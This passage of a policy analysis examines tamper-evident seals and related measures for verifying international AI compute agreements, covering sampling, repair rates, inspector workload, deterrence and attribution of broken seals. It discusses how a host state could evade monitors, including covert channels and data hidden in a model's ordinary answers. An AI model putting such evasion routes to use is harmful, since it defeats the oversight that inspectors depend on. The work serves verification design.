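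| 12,500 servers | 1 | 11,875 | Not possible in one round |
| 1,389 racks | 14 | 267 | 535 |
| 1,389 racks | 1 | 1,320 | Not possible in one round |

With a *d* of 0.5, inspectors would have to check every server five times to find a single altered one with 95% confidence. This assumes that the checks are independent, which they aren't if inspectors look at the same seal in the same way each time.

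### How often repairs open the seals

These calculations assume that a seal stays closed between visits unless someone tampers with it, but technicians will also open some seals to make repairs. Published failure data differ widely, mostly because the sources count different things.

The usual baseline for failure rates is Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer figure of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware, from a Meta job with about 32,000 accelerators. At that rate, 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each would have about 29 interruptions a day. The paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 accelerators, or 80 a day, so failures may increase faster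 than the number of servers.

Most interruptions don't require anyone to open a server. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster with 783 Nvidia B200 accelerators and 135 smaller ones. Most of the failures left the accelerator usable, and few required a reset. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 B200 servers. Ten of the failures produced an error code from the accelerator, and the standard remedy for each of those codes is a restart, a reset or a reboot.

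Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted physical replacements at an American university's computing centre. Its 448 A100 accelerators produced 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, but staff replaced only four of the accelerators. They also replaced two of 608 H100s in 146 days. Overall, they replaced about 0.45% of accelerators a year. But servers also contain memory modules, drives and network cards that can fail. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, which needed the vendor for many of the repairs. If that means 2–5% of servers, this cluster would have 250 to 625 failures a month.

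| Evidence | What it counts | Scaled to 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | Interruptions | 47 a day |
| Lablup | Failures of all kinds | 61 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions on 32,000 accelerators | 29 a day |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures | 8 to 21 a day |
| Cui and colleagues | Replaced accelerators only | 1.2 a day |

The number of legitimate openings is therefore probably between one and 21 a day. Ten a day is a reasonable planning figure, though nobody has published a count of how often technicians open AI servers. At that rate, about three-quarters of the servers would stay unopened for a year if failures were spread evenly. But failures may be concentrated in a few servers. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators kept a server out of a job, so some seals might need replacing repeatedly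 while most stay closed.

Rack doors would open much more often. At ten repairs a day across 1,389 racks, technicians would open each rack between two and three times a year on average, and only about 7% of racks would stay closed all year.

Leaving failed servers in place would avoid most openings. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes Natick, a sealed underwater data centre in which fewer than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. The capsule was filled with nitrogen and had no staff to bump into things, which may explain the difference. Natick's results date from 2020, so they don't show how often current accelerators would fail.

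#### Who has to be present

If technicians can open a server without a witness, a repair gives the host an opportunity to tamper. The most cautious rule would require an inspector to check the old seal, watch the repair and fit a new seal. If each repair takes an hour of the inspector's time, ten repairs a day would take ten hours, slightly more than one inspector's shift. Some repairs will take longer.

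Inspectors could instead come once a week and watch all of that week's repairs. With ten failures a day, about 35 servers, or 0.3% of the cluster, would be waiting for repair on average. At $300,000 each, that is about $10 million of idle hardware.

A cheaper option is to let technicians open an electronic seal themselves while an inspector watches by video. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host could replace the live video with an AI-generated one. They suggest using encrypted cameras that can prove their identity, each in view of another camera, and asking the staff to do unscripted things, such as hold up a code. An inspector could also attend a random tenth of the repairs in person, as long as the technicians didn't know in advance which ones.

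### On site, remotely or in a laboratory

Inspectors who read a seal on site, as the IAEA does with its newer passive seals, get the result immediately and can also look at the vents, the chassis and the neighbouring servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective for export controls but recommend it mainly for high-risk cases, because it takes so much labour. They also describe the Super Micro case, in which a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection, and advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who receives them.

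Remote electronic reporting can cover all 12,500 servers every day, so inspectors don't have to sample. But if an intruder gets past the sensor, the seal keeps sending normal reports, and no inspector is there to notice physical signs of tampering such as a scratch. More frequent reporting also produces more false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading is tolerable in a yearly check, but with one independent reading a day it would produce 12 or 13 alarms every day. Batteries also limit how long the seals last. Even if each seal lasted 12 years, as the Ceramic Seal's designers expected, about three a day would need replacing.

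Laboratory examination, which the IAEA uses for its older metal seals in Vienna, is slower but can find more. For AI hardware, inspectors could have the accelerator or the whole server sent to a laboratory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests taking sampled chips to a neutral site, which a security-conscious host might prefer to letting inspectors into its data centre. The host could remove its storage drives first. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for export controls, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, and could borrow a replacement from a reserve stock. Meeting that deadline would be evidence that the chip was in the country, and the short deadline also limits the time for tampering with the chip or restoring it.

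Sending 299 servers to a laboratory for two weeks once a year would use only about 0.1% of the cluster's annual computing time, but it would require moving about $90 million of hardware by lorry. A sample of 50 would be easier, and would still have a 40% chance of including at least one altered server if 1% were altered. It would mainly serve as a check on the other inspections, because X-rays and a microscope might reveal an attack that inspectors on site miss.

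A sensible plan would be to collect electronic reports from every server or rack door, check several hundred servers on site, and examine a few dozen in a laboratory. MIRI likewise distinguishes quick external checks, which could cover most of a data centre, from opening a server, which always interrupts its work.

### Seals, inspector days and cost

The estimate below is for the 12,500-server cluster with two passive seals on each server. It assumes four sampling rounds a year, each large enough to detect a 1% violation with a *d* of 0.5. The times are guesses, since nobody has timed these tasks on AI servers.

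| Task | Assumptions | Inspector days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking samples | 4 rounds of 591 servers, 20 minutes each | 99 |
| Attending repairs | 10 a day, 1 hour each | 456 |
| Resolving false alarms | 0.1% of servers checked, 5 days each | 12 |
| Total | 8-hour days | 567 |

Labour would cost about $850,000 a year at $1,500 per inspector day, including travel and overheads. Repairs would use 7,300 seals a year. The safeguards seals have no published price, but at $50 each the replacements would add $365,000, for a total of about $1.2 million a year. Fitting the first 25,000 seals, at ten minutes per server, would cost another $1.6 million.

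The accelerators in such a cluster would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each, so even seals at ten times the assumed price would barely affect the total. MIRI has proposed a more elaborate design that surrounds groups of racks with metal enclosures, sensors and radio jammers. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster's cost, which could still be up to $30 million here.

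The shortage of inspectors looks more serious than the cost. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at over 1,300 nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 11 days per site, so this AI cluster would take as much inspection time as about 50 nuclear sites. Its 25,000 seals would roughly match the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. If inspectors checked every server four times a year instead of a sample, inspection time would rise to about 2,800 days, a fifth of the IAEA's time in the field in 2023.

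Attending repairs accounts for 80% of the estimated work and is also the least certain part. It would take about 46 inspector days a year with one opening a day, and nearly 960 with 21. The number of repairs also grows with the number of accelerators, whereas the sample needed to detect a 1% violation hardly grows. For four million accelerators, attending every repair would take about 18,000 inspector days a year, more than the IAEA spends on all its nuclear sites. An agreement covering that many accelerators would need about 40 times as many staff for this task as the single cluster, or it would have to let technicians make most repairs without an inspector present.

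None of this covers servers the host has never declared. Parshall finds that, in many scenarios, searching US commercial and industrial sites for hidden clusters would take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency already makes, roughly 30,000 a year.

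## Whether seals can bind a state that owns the data centre

A seal only leaves evidence of tampering, so it restrains a state that owns the data centre only if the state expects inspectors to find that evidence and act on it. The factors that Sandia National Laboratories lists for adapting safeguards to a new use include who owns the monitored items and the monitoring system, and how quickly someone has to respond to a suspected breach.

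Written out in full, the argument for relying on seals has four premises:

1. The hardware was what the host said it was when the inspectors sealed it.
2. While the seal is intact, nothing that would help the host to cheat can get past the boundary.
3. Both sides trust the seal and the instruments that check it.
4. If a seal looks suspicious, the inspectors investigate, and the host can't escape the consequences by blaming a fault.

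If all four hold, an intact seal shows that the hardware is still as the inspectors verified it, which helps them judge the host's claims about how it is used. The seal alone doesn't support those claims, because an accelerator can run a permitted model one day and a forbidden one the next without anyone touching its enclosure. Evidence of use has to come from another source, such as a network tap or a mechanism on the chip, and the seal protects that source from interference.

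### What was in the server when the inspectors sealed it

An inspector can weigh a drum of nuclear material and measure its radiation before sealing it, but no equally simple measurement exists for a server. If the host hid a device inside the server beforehand, the inspectors' seal will protect that device along with everything else.

Counting the chips is the easy part of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could start checking chips against their unique identifiers within a year. They would need a list of those identifiers, which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares to the itemised inventory that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. Krawec suggests that data centres report their processors, memory, storage and networking equipment in the same way, but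 rates the idea as hard to introduce at present because no international body has the power to demand such reports. A correct count also shows only that the right chips are present, and doesn't rule out that someone has added something.

MIRI suggests looking for additions by X-raying components and comparing the images with those of a part known to be good, an established way to detect counterfeit electronics. X-rays should reveal an extra chip on a circuit board. But if the manufacturer was helping the host, the reference part may contain the same addition, and the comparison would miss it.

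Changes inside an accelerator chip are much harder to find. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. A laboratory can remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each under an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by using a different copy of the chip for each layer. For a chip with 100 layers, one complete image would use up 100 accelerators, which would cost about $3 million at $30,000 each. The laboratory could save money by examining only the part of the chip that handles security.

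Even a complete picture shows only that the chip matches its design, which someone still has to check for hidden weaknesses. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026, working draft) also cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, so the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which Ilhan and others concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary.

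MIRI estimates that destructively examining a random sample of ten complete racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time, and is unsure whether the inspectors or the host would have the advantage. It suggests concentrating on components that are cheap to replace and make good hiding places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes ordinary physical inspection as deployable now, but repeats a warning by Brundage and others that the highest level of auditing, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

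A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to consider that an American company designed the accelerators and that the US government might have asked it to change the design. An American inspector examining Nvidia accelerators in China would have less reason to suspect the design and more reason to suspect that someone altered the boards after delivery.

Hidden changes can be difficult to keep secret. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design involves several layers of approval, and that many people in the company would normally know about it. Any of them could report it, but this is less reassuring if the government controls the company and punishes whistleblowers.

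A better answer is to rely less on the chip. If inspectors depend on an accelerator to report its own work accurately, a hidden change to the chip can defeat the whole scheme. If they instead record the data entering and leaving a group of accelerators, they do not need to trust the chips inside, provided the chips have no other way to communicate. Inspectors then have to search for undeclared transmitters and storage. This is still difficult because such devices keep getting smaller, but it is easier than checking every transistor.

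### What can cross an intact boundary

This approach makes the boundary more important. An unbroken seal on a rack shows that nobody has opened the door, but information can still leave while the door is shut. A study by Cankaya, published by MIRI's governance team in May 2026, examines how well inspectors could stop such leaks. It assumes that inspectors have tapped the optical cables of an untrusted data centre and that the host is trying to get data past them. Possible routes include radio waves, sound, power cables, cooling water, hidden optical fibres and people's pockets.

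The study aims to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits per second, which is far cheaper than blocking it completely and still rules out the most worrying transfers. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 560 billion bits, which would take over three years to move at 5 kilobits per second. Training a model across several sites requires much faster links, so a host couldn't use these routes to add a sealed cluster to a secret training run.

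A standard result in engineering, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, shows what the inspectors have to achieve. The maximum rate of a channel is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Limiting a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second means making the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

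Inspectors can weaken the signal with metal enclosures, filters on the power cables and gaps between racks. They can also raise the noise by transmitting their own. Sensors that detect unexpected signals force the host to transmit more quietly. The inspectors know what noise they transmit, so these sensors can subtract it, but the host can't. Inspections can also find equipment that has no good reason to be there.

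MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's price. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which MIRI expects to cost more than the enclosure. It also assumes mass production, but manufacturers now make suitable power filters largely by hand, and MIRI could not establish how far the price would fall.

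These findings are based on three weeks of reading, and nobody has built a prototype. The list of routes may be incomplete, and the study asks readers to look for gaps. Some existing shielded enclosures perform very well, but AI racks need openings for air, power and many optical cables. Laboratory tests are needed to find out whether cheap metal boxes and noise can compensate for those openings. The study recommends building a prototype and having people attack it before anyone relies on the design.

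The target of five kilobits per second is also too loose to stop text. It is slow for moving a model, but it allows about 625 characters, or roughly 100 English words, every second. Suppose the agreement allows a model for medical research and the host secretly uses it to plan cyberattacks. The model is already inside, so only the questions and answers have to cross the boundary, and they would fit easily within the limit. Cankaya's system overview treats this kind of violation, an approved model put to a forbidden use, as the hardest to detect. A kilobit limit therefore protects well against moving models or joining a large training run, but inspectors would have to account for what the accelerators were computing to catch secret questions.

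Data can also leak through the monitored cables, and no seal or enclosure would prevent this. Cankaya and colleagues consider a host that hides information in the small random variations of a model's ordinary answers. For a cluster of 200,000 accelerators working at full capacity, they calculate a worst case of about 40 megabits per second, which is 8,000 times MIRI's 5 kilobits and enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors could remove most of the host's freedom to choose these variations by requiring it to keep enough records for them to reproduce each answer exactly.

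### Equipment that both sides can trust

Inspectors worry that the host has altered their instruments, and the host worries that the instruments are spying. Arms-control specialists have separate names for the two checks that follow from this. Certification is the host's check that a piece of equipment is safe to bring in and won't reveal secrets. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment is genuine and gives true results. (The word also refers to the codes that protect a seal's messages, which are only a part of this.)

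Each side's check undermines the other's. If the host takes an instrument away to certify it, the inspectors can no longer be sure that it is unaltered, and the host has the same doubt if the inspectors then take it back to authenticate it.

Letting the host dismantle a random sample before installation, as Baker and colleagues suggest for monitoring devices, avoids this. The host is never alone with the devices that go into use, but it can still check the sample for signs of tampering by the inspectors. Assuming that dismantling a device reveals any hidden microphone, a host that dismantled five of ten devices would have an even chance of finding a microphone hidden in one of them, and would be certain to find one if the inspectors had bugged all ten. The inspectors can therefore plant only a few, and they risk a scandal each time.

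Authentication can work the same way after installation. Cankaya suggests making the simplest parts of a monitoring system, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre to another, easy to swap, so that either side can demand one at short notice and take it to a laboratory. The host may refuse to let anything with a memory leave the building, since it could contain secrets, but a glass splitter has no memory.

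Each side can put its own seal on the cupboard where they keep the spare instruments between uses. Neither side can then open it alone without leaving evidence, which protects the host as well.

Weapons laboratories have tried to build instruments that both sides of an inspection could trust to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. One, called CIVET, analysed radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and showed the inspectors only a yes or a no. Another, TRIS, used custom circuits to compare radiation patterns. But according to Cankaya, three decades of such work have produced only extremely simple chips that both sides could trust, whereas AI accelerators are extremely complex.

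The simplest seals are the easiest for the host to certify, because a copper cap or a patch of reflective particles can't record a conversation. The device that reads the seal is harder to certify because it contains a camera and a computer. The two sides could each photograph the seal with their own camera and compare the pictures on the spot, and the host could check the inspectors' pictures before those left the building. A photograph that shows only the seal contains nothing the host needs to hide.

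Baker and colleagues point out that publishing a device's design lets everyone test it but also helps the host find ways to fool it. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. Harack and colleagues favour more openness, with cash prizes for finding flaws, arguing that even the United States and China might miss something that a large number of outsiders would find. Particle tags should suit an open approach, because their security depends on a random pattern being hard to copy, not on keeping the method secret. The prizes would also subject seals to independent attacks, which most have never faced.

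### The covert adversary

The objections so far assume a host that will try anything. MIRI and Cankaya instead assume a covert adversary, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, which will exploit any weakness but only if detection is unlikely. It wants the benefits of the agreement, such as restraint by its rivals, and would lose them if it were exposed.

Suppose that the host would gain *G* from a secret violation and lose *L* if inspectors exposed it, and that it expects exposure with probability *q*. If exposure also costs it the gain, cheating pays only when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, or in other words when

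*q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter a host that would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain from a violation. If its loss would be only a tenth of its gain, inspectors would need to catch it more than 90% of the time. The strength of seal that an agreement requires therefore depends heavily on how the other parties would react to a violation, and better seals can only partly make up for weak penalties.

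This is also why a seal can be useful without being unbreakable. A host that cheats covertly has to avoid detection every time, whereas an attacker in ordinary computer security needs to succeed only once. Suppose a host has to open 1,000 servers, and each opening has a 0.5% chance of leaving a trace that inspectors find. Laboratory testers would call such a seal useless, yet the host would have less than a 1% chance of opening all 1,000 servers undetected.

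The calculation assumes that inspectors examine every server and that the chances of detection are independent from one server to the next. They may not be, since a state could, as Cankaya concedes, build a replica of the sealed equipment, practise in secret and use only the attacks that proved reliable. Adding a second seal of the same kind would then achieve little. A different kind of check, such as a camera or a sensor inside the case, would help more, because the host would have to defeat both the seal and the other check on every attempt. MIRI also suggests keeping the host uncertain, for example by telling it only that a sensor performs better than a certain figure.

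Some states won't cheat covertly. If a government openly leaves the agreement, seals give the other parties early warning at most, and only something like FlexHEG's enclosures could stop that government from using the accelerators. A government may also openly refuse entry to inspectors, which prevents them from detecting any particular act. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation practice, a refusal to cooperate can be grounds for presuming a violation, and that an AI agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself. Iran's treatment of inspectors since 2025 suggests that such a rule won't always restore access.

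The model is weakest where one altered server would be enough, because the host then needs to get away with it only once.

### When a broken seal might be a fault

Deterrence requires that exposure lead to a loss, but a damaged seal doesn't show what caused the damage. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The host has little to fear if it can plausibly blame any anomaly on a malfunction, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

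In a cluster of 12,500 servers, finding a suspicious seal is only weak evidence that the host has cheated. If inspectors sampled 598 servers with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they would find at least one suspicious seal on about 45% of visits to an honest host. If the host had altered 1% of the servers and inspectors recognised half of the alterations they examined, that figure would be about 97%. Inspectors who had thought there was a 10% chance of cheating should therefore raise their estimate to only about 19% after finding at least one suspicious seal.

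A good second check makes far more difference. If a laboratory clears 99 of every 100 false alarms and confirms nine of every ten real cases, the same inspectors should put the chance of cheating at about 95% after one confirmed case. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either rate for seals on servers, but they illustrate why the follow-up deserves as much attention as the seal.

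Inspectors can also learn from the number of suspicious seals, since an honest host would average 0.6 per visit and the cheating host about 3.6. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate in the auditing equipment, and they could do the same for seals. If inspectors checked all 12,500 servers, they should expect 12 or 13 false alarms, and the chance of an honest host having more than 22 would be below 1%. A limit of 22 would let a host pass off about ten real openings as faults. That would be tolerable if a violation required thousands of servers, but the limit would be useless against a violation that required only one.

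The parties would have to measure the ordinary fault rate on working servers before the agreement started. Otherwise they would be arguing about the limit and about whether the host had violated it at the same time. The host would have an incentive to inflate the fault rate during this trial, because a high rate would justify a generous limit later.

A host that wanted to open a server could often use a real hardware failure nearby as an excuse. Using Meta's experience with Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. To make this excuse harder to use, the agreement could require the host to report each repair before starting it, keep the failed part and hand it over on request. Opening a server without a report would then be a violation, whatever the reason.

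Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and always end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft doesn't set out the steps, and treats the meaning of "investigation" as partly political. If a seal were damaged, the inspectors might begin by photographing it and stopping all work on the server. The host would have a day to produce the repair record and camera footage. If these didn't explain the damage, a laboratory would examine the seal and then, if necessary, the server. Missing a deadline would count against the host, so that it couldn't wait for interest to fade.

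No procedure can always establish why a seal broke, so the agreement would need a rule for unexplained breaks. Perhaps the host would pay for the inspectors to verify the server from scratch, which would avoid an accusation that nobody can prove.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to put more pressure on the host. Hardware in the data centre would encrypt each newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, so the host couldn't use the model until the inspectors released theirs. If a seal or a record looked wrong, the inspectors could withhold their key until the host explained the problem. Because the model is valuable, the host would have a strong reason to cooperate. But the scheme depends on trusted encryption hardware inside the host's building, which brings back the problem of verifying what was in the box when the inspectors sealed it. It also gives the inspecting state a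 way to delay a rival's work, so the agreement would need to limit how long it could withhold the key.

### Seals as one layer among several

Designs such as FlexHEG put a trusted processor inside a protected enclosure and rely on its reports. A host that got inside the enclosure without leaving a trace might extract the secret key and produce false reports that looked genuine, and inspectors would have no separate record to compare them with.

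In the system overview, by contrast, Cankaya expects full protection against tampering by a highly capable state to remain unsolved in the near future, and perhaps permanently. Seals and physical unclonable functions can help, but the system never relies on them alone. It also does not require both sides to trust the same chip.

The system fingerprints the traffic of each group of accelerators, much as Cankaya and colleagues propose for a whole data centre. When the inspectors pick some fingerprints to check, the host has to supply the matching data to three isolated computers in its own building. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party supplies the last. Each computer repeats the computation and checks it against the rules, and a result is released only if all three agree.

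| | Sealed trusted hardware | Cankaya's layered system |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors rely on | A protected processor beside the accelerator | Agreement between computers from different suppliers |
| Role of seals and enclosures | Central | Helpful, checked at random |
| If the host defeats one enclosure unnoticed | It may be able to forge that device's reports | It still has to fool the other checks |
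| Guards and cameras | Useful, especially with weaker enclosures | Essential |
| Stage of development | Proposals and early prototyping | Working draft |

To cheat, a host would have to make a tap produce false fingerprints that still matched when three different computers repeated the work, which is much harder than reclosing a seal. Switching off the tap would not be enough, because the missing fingerprints would be obvious.

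Cankaya's system requires the inspecting side to continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the taps' cables, the outside perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sound. Inspectors check only a random sample of the seals, if there are any. Nuclear inspectors use seals because they can't stay on site, so a system that needs permanent guards or cameras loses part of the advantage of seals.

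*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a precedent for such supervision, the continuous monitoring of factory exits under START, and estimates that a similar arrangement for data centres could be ready in less than two years. It says existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides can monitor them. Seals would then have a smaller role. They would cover the inside of the servers, where the host's technicians work and cameras can't see, and preserve some evidence if a camera failed. They would also protect equipment in transit and in storage, where it may be unguarded.

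The layered system is no better tested than the sealed one. The draft includes questions for readers about where the verifier's equipment should be, how to install and power the taps securely, and how to settle disputes over faults. The system overview, the MIRI study and the fingerprinting paper also share a lead author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

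According to Krawec, the IAEA reaches its conclusions about a state by comparing what the state declares with what inspectors find and what the agency learns from open sources and other governments. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for AI, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three could also make seals more effective. For example, a state that wanted to open thousands of servers would need technicians, whom inspectors could interview.
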